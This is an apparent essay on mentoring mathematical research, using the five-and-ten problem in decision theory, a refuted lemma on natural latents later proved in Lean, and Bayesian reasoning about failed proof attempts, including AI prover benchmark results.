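Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, wrote out the derivation for this fairer kind of agent and marked two steps that do not always work. Both infer from the existence of a proof that the agent will find it. Since the agent acts on the first payoff it can prove for each bill, these steps assume that it knows the order of its own search. For example, an agent will take the five if it first checks whether the five pays 5 and whether the ten pays 0, but it will take the ten if it checks the highest payoff first for both bills.

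### What "if" means in the failed proof

The mentee's argument goes wrong at the step "it isn't true that 5 pays more than 10, so there is no such proof". The agent is looking for a proof of a sentence like P, not a proof that 5 pays more, and P is true if the agent takes 5. The mentee read the second half of P as "if I were to take 10, I would get 0", which is a false counterfactual (a claim about what would happen if things were otherwise). The hidden lemma is that a provable "if" sentence about an action describes what the action would bring about. This lemma fails for every action that the agent provably doesn't take, so the error is a case of terms that don't capture what their author meant.

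The mismatch appears even without Löb's theorem. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) consider a program that always outputs "Low", where High, Medium and Low pay 3, 2 and 1. Another program evaluates these options by searching for proofs, starting with the best payoff. It can prove in arithmetic that the first program never outputs Medium, so it can also prove "if it outputs Medium, the payoff is 3". The evaluator may therefore recommend Medium, although High is better. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. The five-and-ten agent treats "if" in the same faulty way, and Löb's theorem adds only that an agent reasoning about itself can be led to act on this fault.

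Demski and Garrabrant think the example shows that nobody can say precisely what it means to consider an action that one isn't going to take, even in a world with nothing else to be uncertain about. The question looks easy to an outside observer, who can replace one agent with another and see what happens, but the agent can't do this because its own program is a fixed part of the world it is studying. They aren't predicting that advanced AI systems will take the smaller sum.

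### Taking any action that one can prove one won't take

The first repair is the chicken rule, which Vladimir Nesov suggested. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) gives the agent a hypothetical device that can tell whether any sentence has a proof. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether arithmetic proves that it won't take some action. If so, it takes that action at once. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe.

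Suppose arithmetic proved "if I take 10, I get 0". It also proves "if I take 10, I get 10", so it would prove "I don't take 10". The rule would then make the agent take 10, and arithmetic would have proved something false. If arithmetic proves only truths, this never happens, so the agent can prove only the real payoffs. It takes the ten dollars without using the rule.

Benson-Tilsen's version of the rule is to check the highest conceivable payoff first for every action. He proves that no other search strategy guarantees the best action for a simple class of agents that know their own search order. If an agent following this rule could prove that it won't take the ten, it could also prove that taking the ten yields the highest conceivable payoff, so it would take the ten.

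Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule, and the rule is hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

### Conditional probabilities and exploration

Using probabilities seems a natural way to avoid the problem, since real agents are rarely certain of anything. Research on whether agents will preserve their own properties over time has taken this approach. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility, partly because Löb's theorem obstructed earlier work on agents that rely on proofs.

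An agent could rate each action by the payoff it expects given that it takes the action. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(B and A)/P(A). If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten dollars, the numerator and denominator for that action are both zero, so the probability is undefined.

A little uncertainty makes the fraction meaningful, but the result can still be misleading. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that will almost certainly take a bad action, and would take the best one only if cosmic rays damaged its circuits. If it takes the best action, it is probably broken, so the best action looks terrible. The calculation correctly shows what the action would be evidence for, but the agent needed to know what the action would achieve.

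*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that learning from experience doesn't automatically help either. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements roughly as a betting market sets prices. Suppose one very rich trader bets that the ten would pay badly if the agent took it. The bet lowers the agent's estimate of what the ten would pay, so the agent takes the five and the bet is void. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round.

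The agent can settle such bets by exploring, which means occasionally taking each action at random. Garrabrant's agent then learns to take the ten nearly every time. But an agent that explores over many decisions will eventually do something disastrous. It can also learn the wrong lesson, because taking an action unpredictably may have different results from being the sort of agent that takes it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. The interviewer would reject an applicant that planned to steal, but a random theft might go unforeseen and unpunished, so exploration would make stealing look profitable.

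### The troll under the bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes another weakness shared by the chicken rule and exploration, and credits all of the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or take a worse route for 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will get −10. An agent that uses probabilities and the chicken rule crosses for a dumb reason if it crosses only because it had given crossing a probability of zero.

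Suppose the agent can prove "if I cross, I get −10". It will then prefer the other route, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule. In that case the troll blows up the bridge and the agent does get −10. The statement is therefore true if the agent can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove it, so it never crosses. It would refuse even if the explosion meant a loss of only a millionth of a unit. The same argument works for an agent that explores, provided it respects proofs and the troll also punishes random crossings.

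One commenter thinks the agent's caution may be sane. An agent that crosses only when it has proved that crossing is good must have proved its own logic consistent, and only an inconsistent system can prove that. Demski replies that a chess player has to work out a move's consequences before deciding whether only a madman would play it. Otherwise the player may avoid a move only because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because the player avoids it. His reply persuasively describes what we want from "would", but doesn't define it. He also warns against just dropping the chicken rule, since that would bring back the ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls.

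### Separate accounts of "would"

A more ambitious repair is to stop deriving counterfactuals from logical "if" sentences. An early suggestion in the comments on Slepnev's 2011 post was to call such a sentence silly if its shortest proof works by showing that its first part is false. Slepnev answered that he could defeat the test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* raises a similar problem for a proposal by Garrabrant.

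In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski (2021) treats beliefs about what would happen as a separate kind of belief. Probability theory constrains how probabilities fit together without determining which ones to assign, and he wants similar constraints for counterfactuals. A minimal one is that if the agent takes the action, whatever it predicted must happen. This is enough to block the troll argument, because an agent could prove "if I cross, I get −10" and still expect that crossing would go well.

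It also allows too much. Demski argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, somebody can offer it bets it is sure to lose. So he wants the two to agree in real situations without the agent computing one from the other, which would let them differ inside a hypothetical argument like the troll's. He had not constructed such an agent when he wrote the post.

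*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) deals with the undefined fraction differently. An agent that considers an action it never takes concludes that it must be in a universe other than the real one. This gives the agent something definite to calculate, but the result depends on which other universes it thinks likely. Demski and Garrabrant describe a person who reasons in much the same way, saying they would have to be blind to take the five.

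### Telling a slip in logic from confusion about agency

An exchange in the comments under Slepnev's 2012 post resembles a supervision session. A commenter called gRR tried to design a world in which an agent that prefers short proofs would fall for a spurious one. In the argument, gRR inferred "S is provable" from "it is provable that S is provable". Slepnev asked why that followed, and gRR immediately admitted the error. The inference holds if the system proves only truths, but by Löb's theorem such a system can't prove in general that it holds. The correction fixed one logical step and did not change gRR's idea of an agent.

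cousin_it told gRR that the proof lacked "a compelling internal idea" and that rearranging symbols would only bring subtler mistakes. So gRR redesigned the world to make the proof easy, then noticed that the result didn't answer the original question. The new world paid more for the supposedly bad action, so an agent that took it wasn't being fooled. Checking the proof line by line could not have revealed this fault, which the earlier design shared. gRR remarked that the earlier design would have been wrong even with a valid proof.

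A mentor whose mentee is stuck on the five-and-ten problem can start with a case that doesn't need Löb's theorem: "This program always takes 5. Is it true that if it takes 10, it gets 0?" A mentee who says no may only need to learn that in logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false. The mentor can then ask whether "if it takes 10, it gets a million" is also true, and which of the two sentences the program should use to choose. A mentee who sees that neither sentence helps has found the hidden lemma. One who accepts both and yet says the agent has "discovered that the ten is worthless" has learned the rule but still reads "if" as a claim about what would happen.

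A mentor can also ask which line of the program turns a proof into an action. In *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a learner objects to the use of Löb's theorem, and a respondent asks which algorithm the learner has in mind. Proving that the agent takes 5 is different from taking 5, and a program with the chicken rule would take 10 after finding that proof. A mentee who justifies "if P is provable, then P" by saying that proofs are reliable has made a logical mistake, because that reason would apply to every sentence. The correct justification comes from the agent's program. A mentee who can give that justification but insists that any real agent would still take 10 is relying on an idea of agency that isn't in the program, and the mentor can ask them to write that idea down.

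Some mentees will say that the agent is just badly programmed, and others have made similar arguments. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* blames a rule that amounts to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". A commenter on Garrabrant's post blames the approximation, since some idealised proof-based agents avoid the problem without the chicken rule. The mentor can ask the mentee for a better program and test it on the troll.

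## A refuted lemma about natural latents, 2025–2026

In August 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell published a lemma they had needed for months. In October, two other researchers showed it was false. All four wrote openly about what they tried and what they got wrong. A year later, Lorell published a computer-checked proof of the theorem he and Wentworth had needed the lemma for.

The theorem is part of a theory about when two minds can translate each other's concepts. Two agents may make identical predictions using quite different unobserved variables, called latents. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent, Alice, can guarantee that her latent is a function of whatever latent another agent, Bob, uses. If it is, Bob's latent contains enough information to work out hers.

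### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Somebody flips the coin a thousand times in the morning and a thousand times in the afternoon, and records the results as X₁ and X₂. The morning's record helps to predict the afternoon's, but only because it gives information about the bias. Once we know the bias, the records are independent. A latent with this property mediates between X₁ and X₂.

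The other property, redundancy, means roughly that either record is enough to find out about the latent. The weak version requires that once we know one record, the other adds no information about the latent. The bias comes fairly close to meeting this requirement. The morning's flips provide about 4.4 bits about it, and the afternoon's add only about half a bit. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.) The strong version requires that each record alone determine the latent. The bias fails that test, because a thousand flips are too few to determine its tenth decimal place. The side the coin favours nearly passes, since the two records usually have the same majority.

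All natural latents satisfy mediation, but stochastic ones need only weak redundancy, while deterministic ones need strong redundancy. Alice needs a deterministic latent because Bob could use either record, X₁ or X₂, as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. Her latent must therefore be a function of each record separately. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if such a latent also mediates, it gives her the guarantee.

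They wanted to show that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with errors of similar size. For the coin, one could round the bias. Whether the coin lands mostly heads or mostly tails is easy to recover from either record, but it mediates poorly because the morning's flips would still help to tell a 60% coin from a 90% one. Keeping more decimal places improves mediation but makes the last places harder to recover. If the conjecture is right, a good compromise between the two always exists.

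When the conditions hold exactly, the proof is short. The possible pairs of records fall into separate blocks, X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block, and the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. The difficulty is in the approximate case, where one first has to choose a measure of error.

### The lemma and its three steps

Wentworth and Lorell used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q, it is

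D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x)/Q(x) ).

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the average increase in log loss or compressed length when data come from P but the model assumes Q. The order matters. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, D(P‖Q) is about 0.144 and D(Q‖P) is about 0.131. A latent's error on a condition is D(P‖Q), where P is the true joint distribution and Q is the distribution that results from imposing the condition. In the earlier coin example, the error is zero for mediation and about 0.35 nats, or half a bit, for each of the two redundancy conditions. Nats are the units that natural logarithms produce.

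In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the conjecture, then spent most of the next four months working on it themselves. Their proof appeared in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists". It begins by resampling the latent, which means drawing a new latent Λ′ at random from the distribution of Λ given X₂. In the coin example, this means drawing a bias at random given the afternoon's flips. Λ′ depends on the morning's flips only through the afternoon's, so one of the redundancy conditions now holds exactly.

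The rest of the proof starts with a latent that can't be improved on one condition without making another worse. It then merges values of the latent that make the same predictions, until each record nearly determines the latent. The merging works only if one redundancy condition holds exactly, so the proof depended on resampling being safe.

Wentworth and Lorell's lemma in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) was supposed to show that if both redundancy conditions hold for Λ with an error of at most ε, the one that resampling does not make exact still holds for Λ′ with an error of at most 9ε.

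Their first step shrinks all the errors by replacing Λ with a variable that equals Λ with a small probability z and otherwise takes a blank value that carries no information. Every error in the lemma becomes z times its old size. If the lemma failed for any latent, it would therefore fail by the same factor for latents with arbitrarily small errors, so proving it for very small errors is enough.

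The second step replaces KL divergence with ordinary distance. When P and Q are nearly equal,

D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ ( √P(x) − √Q(x) )².

The sum is the squared straight-line distance between two points whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities (the squared Hellinger distance).

In the third step, they move from the distribution of Λ given X₂ to its distribution given both records, then to its distribution given X₁, and finally to the distribution of Λ′ given X₁. Each move covers an average distance of at most √(ε/2), so by the triangle inequality the average distance between the first and last distributions is at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring this and doubling it gives 9ε. They expected that somebody could skip one move and reduce the factor from 9 to 4.

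### Shrinking both distributions together

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood took up the larger proof as a project at Dovetail. Harwood co-led Dovetail's fellowship and was not a mentee, so this was not an example of supervision. The two write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they wanted some experience with proofs about natural latents and hoped to improve the bound. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw.

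The error lies in how the first two steps fit together. If P gives some value of the latent a probability of 0.4 and Q gives it 0.1, then after the shrinking step these probabilities are 0.4z and 0.1z, and nearly all the remaining probability is on the blank value. The difference between them, 0.3z, goes to zero as z does, but their ratio is still 4, and the approximation in the second step requires a ratio close to 1.

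For small z, the KL divergence is about (0.4 ln 4 − 0.3)z, or 0.255z. The approximation gives 2(√0.4 − √0.1)²z, which is 0.2z. The true value is about 1.27 times the approximation, however small z is. The discrepancy depends only on the ratio:

| P(x)/Q(x) | True KL divergence ÷ approximation, for small z |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.4 |

The last column keeps growing as the ratio grows, so no larger constant would repair the step.

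Wentworth and Lorell at first thought the flaw might not be fatal. Gillen had pointed to a term in the expansion that does not vanish, and they replied that the whole expansion is multiplied by P(x), which does vanish. That is true, but the quantity they were approximating vanishes just as fast, so the relative error stays the same. They soon agreed that the approximation needs Q(x)/P(x) to be close to 1 and that their construction does not provide this.

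To justify the step in their proof, they showed that a small KL divergence forces P and Q close together in ordinary distance, and inferred that the approximation must then be accurate. This is true for a fixed P with no zero probabilities, but how close Q has to come depends on P, and the shrinking step changes P as well. Cauchy made the same kind of mistake when he assumed that the same number of terms in a series would be enough at every point. When a proof lets something shrink to zero, a mentor can ask what else changes as it shrinks.

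An early reader commented that the shrinking step felt like magic and seemed suspicious, though everything else made sense. Wentworth and Lorell replied that they had worked out the geometry first and found the shrinking trick later, which left only connecting the two. Each piece is sound under its own conditions, so someone who checks a proof one step at a time can easily approve both.

### A counterexample with two cameras

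A lemma can be true even if a step in its proof is wrong, but Gillen and Harwood also had counterexamples from a computer search. The following invented counterexample also refutes the lemma and is easier to follow.

Two cameras watch for a fox. The second camera sees it on one night in a thousand. The first camera misses it on one in a thousand of those nights, and never sees it when the second does not. Whenever both see it, a ranger tosses a fair coin and puts a tick in a notebook if the coin lands heads. On other nights there is no tick. Let X₁ and X₂ be what the first and second cameras saw, and let Λ be whether there is a tick.

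Once we know what the first camera recorded, the second adds no information about the tick, so that error is exactly zero. The error in the other direction is about 0.7 millionths, because the cameras disagree on only one night in a million and the first therefore adds very little information once we know what the second recorded.

Now resample from the second camera. The ranger tosses the coin whenever that camera sees the fox, and so occasionally makes a tick on a night when the first camera saw nothing. Such a tick is highly informative, since it proves that the second camera saw a fox when the odds against this were about a million to one. The error in the other redundancy condition rises to about 7.1 millionths, which is ten times the original error, and the lemma allowed only nine. If the cameras disagree on one night in a trillion, the factor is about 20. It has no upper limit. (The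 lemma assumed that no probability is exactly zero, but very small positive probabilities in place of the zeros hardly change these figures.)

In Gillen and Harwood's first published counterexample, the ratio of the errors was just over 10. Within days, with Lorell's help, they had cases in which the ratio goes to infinity.

### Two teams blame their computers

Both teams at first mistook counterexamples to the lemma for errors. While testing it, Wentworth and Lorell had found similar cases with almost all the probability on a single outcome, and dismissed them as numerical error. Gillen spent a full day looking for a bug in his code before he started to reconsider, because he and Harwood had checked the proof carefully and felt confident of every step. They had run the search only to get evidence for a tighter bound before trying to prove one.

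This was a reasonable mistake. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it cannot distinguish 1 from 1 − 10⁻¹⁸. One of the stronger counterexamples uses probabilities of around 10⁻⁹⁰. The lemma fails worst for the distributions on which this arithmetic is least reliable. Gillen and Harwood settled the matter with sympy, a program for exact and high-precision calculation. They then moved to Mathematica after finding a bug in sympy that occasionally dropped precision.

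The proof also affected how everybody read the numbers. Without it, a ratio above 9 would have been an interesting result to check, but because the proof seemed sound, the ratio looked like a bug. Wentworth and Lorell published a plot of their numerical search with the lemma. The largest ratios seemed to fit comfortably under the bound, and the pair attributed some irregularities to the optimiser failing to find the maximum.

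### Looking for a better measure of error

Once Wentworth and Lorell accepted that the flaw was real, they thought there was a more than 80% chance that it was fatal to a large part of their theory. They suspected that KL divergence was the wrong way to measure error, and began asking what the right measure would have to do.

Wentworth and Lorell's first candidate for the new error ignored the latent and compared only predictions about the observations. In a reply, somebody asked whether this made the redundancy conditions trivial, and they conceded that it did. Imposing one of those conditions changes how the latent depends on the observations but leaves the distribution of the observations alone, so the new error would be zero for every latent.

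They then worked backwards from the proof they wanted. Let f₁ and f₂ be the operations that impose the two redundancy conditions on a distribution x, and let d be a measure of distance. If d obeys the triangle inequality, then

d(x, f₂(f₁(x))) ≤ d(x, f₂(x)) + d(f₂(x), f₂(f₁(x))).

If f₂ never moves two distributions further apart, the last term is at most d(x, f₁(x)), so the error from imposing both conditions is at most the sum of the separate errors. They therefore wanted a measure that obeys the triangle inequality, never increases when one imposes a condition, and agrees with KL divergence between the original distribution and its altered version. Ordinary Euclidean distance has the first two properties, but the third was harder to satisfy.

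After an evening's work with a language model, they proved that KL divergence satisfies this sum rule even though it does not obey the triangle inequality. This did not rescue the lemma, because the sum rule averages over the original distribution and the lemma requires an average over the resampled one. In the camera example, a tick on a night when the first camera saw nothing has probability zero under the original distribution, so it adds nothing to that average, but it accounts for most of the average over the resampled distribution.

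On 31 October, about two weeks after learning of the flaw, Lorell published a proof that works for another measure, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025). To calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence of U and V, one takes their average M = (U + V)/2 and then

JS(U‖V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M).

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two distributions, U and V, and shows us one sample from the chosen one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the amount of information the sample gives us about the toss, so it cannot exceed one bit, whereas KL divergence has no upper bound. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence also obeys the triangle inequality. With this divergence, the old third step works almost as before, and the two conflicting steps are unnecessary.

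If Λ has redundancy errors ε₁ and ε₂ and a mediation error ε_med, resampling it from X₁ makes the first redundancy error zero. The second is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², and the mediation error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)². Neither exceeds five times the sum of the original errors. This improves on the original lemma, which did not cover mediation. In the camera example, the Jensen–Shannon error grows by a factor of about 1.8.

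### The case for keeping KL divergence

Lorell was not sure he should switch to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It looked somewhat ad hoc to him beside KL divergence, and he wanted a better reason for choosing it than that the proof works. At least in this theory, it was a proof-generated concept in Lakatos's sense, and it lacked the third property on the list.

One commenter argued that people too often use KL divergence when they just want to know how different two distributions are. It measures how much is lost by modelling a true distribution with a false one, which makes it asymmetric, so anyone who wishes it were symmetric is probably using the wrong tool. A second commenter asked what "true" could mean if the probabilities are only somebody's degrees of belief. A third thought KL divergence was right for natural latents because the theory is about which concepts minds will converge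 on. Minds should prefer concepts that make prediction and compression efficient, and KL divergence measures that efficiency.

The third argument seems the strongest because it starts from the theory's purpose. The two measures give different results for the cameras because they weight a rare, very surprising event differently. An agent that is penalized for every surprise in proportion to its logarithm should care about the resampled ticks, even if a measure that ignores most of the surprise makes the proof easier.

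Gillen and Harwood also doubted that a new measure was necessary. The lemma was only one route to the theorem, and they had looked for distributions where every deterministic latent was much worse than the best stochastic one under KL divergence and found none.

### Testing the theorem without the lemma

They spent part of the next few months trying to prove the theorem in another way. In a follow-up note, Harwood observed that three deterministic latents are always available for the two records, which he and Gillen call X and Y. One is a constant, which satisfies redundancy perfectly but leaves all the dependence between X and Y unmediated, an error of I(X;Y). The other two are a copy of X and a copy of Y. Each mediates perfectly, but it may not be possible to recover it from the other variable alone. The error is H(X|Y) for the copy of X and H(Y|X) for the copy of Y, which is the uncertainty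 that remains about the copied variable once we know the other. The best of the three latents therefore has an error equal to the smallest of these quantities.

If every stochastic latent had an error of at least some fixed fraction of that smallest quantity, the theorem would follow. Gillen and Harwood tried several ways to prove this, but none worked. A commenter then showed that it was false. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are a natural latent with zero error, yet I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) are all k bits.

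This refutes the intermediate claim but not the theorem, since the shared bits are themselves a deterministic natural latent. In Lakatos's terms, it is a local but not a global counterexample. Gillen and Harwood based most of their plots on two-valued variables, which cannot produce such a case, but three values are enough. Suppose X and Y both equal 1 half of the time, and otherwise each is independently 2 or 3 with equal probability. Whether they equal 1 is an exact natural latent, but the smallest of the three quantities is half a bit.

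Their numerical evidence for the theorem was still encouraging. With two-valued variables, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one, and they had almost proved this for variables whose two values are equally likely. With three-valued variables, the largest reliable ratios were around 1.79. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the question in a year or two.

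### A proof that nobody wants to read

Lorell announced a proof of the theorem seven months later, in August 2026, after about a month of experiments with language models that write proofs in Lean. The proof shows that, for any two variables with finitely many values and any latent, some function of the two variables has a total deterministic error of at most 1,771 times the latent's total stochastic error. The errors are KL divergences or the equivalent entropies, as in the original conjecture.

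The theorem was true even though the lemma was false. Resampling was an unreliable way to prove it. KL divergence did not invalidate this part of the theory, despite the odds that Wentworth and Lorell had given.

Others soon reduced the constant with help from language models, first to 698 and then to 96. A reader showed that it must be at least about 1.95. This is higher than the 1.82 Gillen and Harwood had seen and the 1.84 Lorell guessed from his own tests, so the numerical searches had again missed the worst cases, though by much less than before.

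Lorell did not write the argument out in prose, and joked that it was unfit for company. A Lean proof of this kind has to be checked differently. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning the program, explains that one first has to ask whether the formal statement matches the intended one. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem could be written as "aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3", which is false in Lean because its natural numbers include zero. Lean still accepts this as a meaningful statement, and would only reject a proof of it.

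There is good evidence that Lorell's statement is the right one. Someone else had formalised the same conjecture by hand before his announcement, and then used his proof to prove that version too. One reader later used a language model to extend the theorem to any number of variables, and reviewed the formal definitions without finding a problem. The reader then noticed that the result covered latents recoverable from all the variables but one, instead of latents recoverable from any single variable, as intended. Lean had correctly checked a proof of a different theorem, and the reader went on to prove the intended one as well.

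### What remains undiagnosed

People disagree about how much it matters that nobody can read such a proof. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that in theory only a proof's existence matters once the statement is correct. He is writing about software, where an engineer wants to know that a program meets its specification. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold instead that a proof should give people insight. They are responding to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician produced with Claude in November 2026. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that proof consists of millions of lines of Lean, and its author released no paper to explain it. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, opens with the mathematician William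 Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems by themselves.

Langley's view holds for some uses of Lorell's theorem. Wentworth and Lorell had planned to abandon stochastic natural latents for deterministic ones if one kind exists whenever the other does. Knowing only that this is true helps with that decision.

The size of the constant, C = 96, limits what else one can do with the result. A constant latent is always available, with a total error of I(X₁;X₂), which is about 2.7 for the biased coin. The total stochastic error of the bias is about 0.7, so the theorem guarantees only a deterministic latent with a total error below 67. It would improve on the constant latent in this example only if C were below about 4. A proof with a constant that small would probably also have to identify what makes the theorem true. One participant similarly argued that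 if the real constant is about 2, a proof that gets only to 500 must rely on mechanisms that explain little.

The proof also gives no convenient way to build the deterministic latent from a given stochastic one, and Lorell would like a constructive proof that does. Resampling was supposed to be part of that construction, and nobody has yet explained in plain terms what replaces it. When a reader asked whether the conjecture was so hard because a theory was missing or because the conjecture was unnatural, Lorell answered that he had no idea.

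A mentee in the same position would know that the claim was true but not what was wrong with their understanding of it. Here, the useful diagnosis came from Gillen and Harwood's work on the failed proof. They identified the ratio that does not shrink, which led people to notice that resampling puts probability where the original distribution had almost none.

People can also learn from arguments produced by language models. One commenter disliked that the new theorem bounds only the total error, and wanted a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one, with a redundancy error larger by at most a fixed factor. The language model Claude Opus 5 showed with a short example that no fixed factor always works. Suppose X is a fair coin toss, Y is a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time, and the stochastic latent reveals X a random 1% of the time and is otherwise blank.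 This latent mediates slightly better than a constant does, so the deterministic latent cannot be a constant. But any other function of X and Y has at least a hundred times the redundancy error of the stochastic latent, and this factor grows without limit as the stochastic latent reveals X less often.

The stochastic latent can be slightly informative by being blank most of the time, which a deterministic latent cannot do. If only the total error counts, the constant latent is allowed again, and in this example its total error is about 0.1% larger than the stochastic latent's.

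## What a failed attempt is evidence of

The flaw in the resampling lemma made Wentworth and Lorell less confident in their theory, though the theorem they needed was true. How much a failed proof should lower confidence depends mostly on how often the person attempting it would miss a proof that exists.

Suppose a mentee is 70% confident in a claim, tries to prove it and fails. If the claim is false, the attempt was bound to fail. If it is true, the attempt fails with some probability m, the mentee's miss rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true after the failure is

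0.7m / (0.7m + 0.3).

If 70 of 100 such claims are true, a novice with a miss rate of 80% fails to prove 56 of the true claims and all 30 of the false ones. After a failure, the probability that the claim is true is therefore 56/86, or 65%. With a miss rate of 30%, the probability is 21/51, or 41%, and with a miss rate of 10%, it is 7/37, or 19%.

These numbers are only illustrative, but beginners do fail often. The mathematician Michael Atiyah called the first year or two of research the most difficult, a time when one struggles unsuccessfully with small problems. A novice's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the claim is true. Where the attempt fails can still be strong evidence about the argument. If a mentor finds a counterexample to the fourth step, the argument as written is invalid, even though the claim is still about 65% likely to be true.

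### What a failure by an AI prover adds

Strong AI provers miss far fewer proofs than a novice does, at least when short proofs exist. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gave five AI systems one attempt at each of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, all with proofs of at most 12 pages. According to First Proof's announcement of the results (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, a program that coordinates several models, solved nine. Anthropic's program Siege solved three and declined to answer five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

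Famous open problems are much harder. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection that were still open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt and $300 of computing to prove or refute each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and four other models settled none.

If a system misses true claims as often as it missed these problems, its failure changes a 70% belief as follows:

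| System and problems | Missed | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, First Proof | 1 of 10 | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra, First Proof | 3 of 10 | 41% |
| Siege, First Proof | 7 of 10 | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Erdős conjectures | 66 of 68 | 69% |

A failure by GPT-6 Astra is substantial evidence if the mentee's claim resembles a First Proof problem and almost none if it resembles an open Erdős conjecture. First Proof also has only ten problems, and one miss in ten is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from under 1% to about 44%.

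A claim can be true without having a short proof. Suppose the 70% chance that the claim is true is split evenly between its having a short proof and its having only a long one, and that a prover misses short proofs 10% of the time and long ones 97% of the time. If the prover fails, the chance that a short proof exists falls from 35% to 5%, but the chance that the claim is true falls only from 70% to 56%. The mentee has learned mainly that they probably didn't overlook an easy argument.

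The calculation changes again if the prover also looks for a refutation. If it refutes false claims as often as it proves true ones, failing at both leaves the 70% unchanged. Current systems do find refutations. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra settled five of the 68 Erdős conjectures, proving three and refuting two. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the 372 open problems on which OpenAI published results in October 2026. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems.

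Repeated failures by one system add less evidence than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the Erdős conjectures in only one of three attempts. A prover with a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

Some failures have nothing to do with mathematics. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the system gave no answer to one problem in an earlier First Proof round because calls to OpenAI's servers kept timing out. In a proof-search program described in *Viva La Vida* (2026), two AI reviewers found real faults in a proof and a third returned a software error. The program stored all three as rejections, so the record looked unanimous. People can also mistake a failure for a success. OpenAI at first thought its model's answer to one of the February 2026 problems was likely correct, but changed its mind after others examined it.

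A failed attempt is most useful when there is a record of where it went wrong. First Proof publishes its systems' logs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the October results, offers ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Outsiders can learn little from the roughly 3,600 problems without a published result, except that they were hard for the model.

A mentee with access to a prover can give it only the step they are stuck on, once as stated and once negated. A single step is often easier to settle than the whole theorem, and trying it need not cost much, since GPT-6 Astra's attempts at all ten First Proof problems cost $36. But someone still has to check that the formal version means the same as the original, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) also stress in *From Solvers to Research*.

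### The smallest interesting case

The calculation so far concerns only whether the claim is true. To find out whether the method is too weak, a condition is missing, or a term means the wrong thing, the mentee has to run tests. The first is to work out the smallest interesting case, which is the simplest example in which the claim could fail. The essay *How To Choose A Subproblem* similarly suggests taking the simplest case one doesn't already understand.

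For groups of matrices, this case is often GL₂, the invertible two-by-two matrices. One-by-one matrices are just numbers, which can be multiplied in any order, so a rule such as (AB)⁻¹ = A⁻¹B⁻¹ holds for them. It fails in GL₂ because the order of multiplication matters there.

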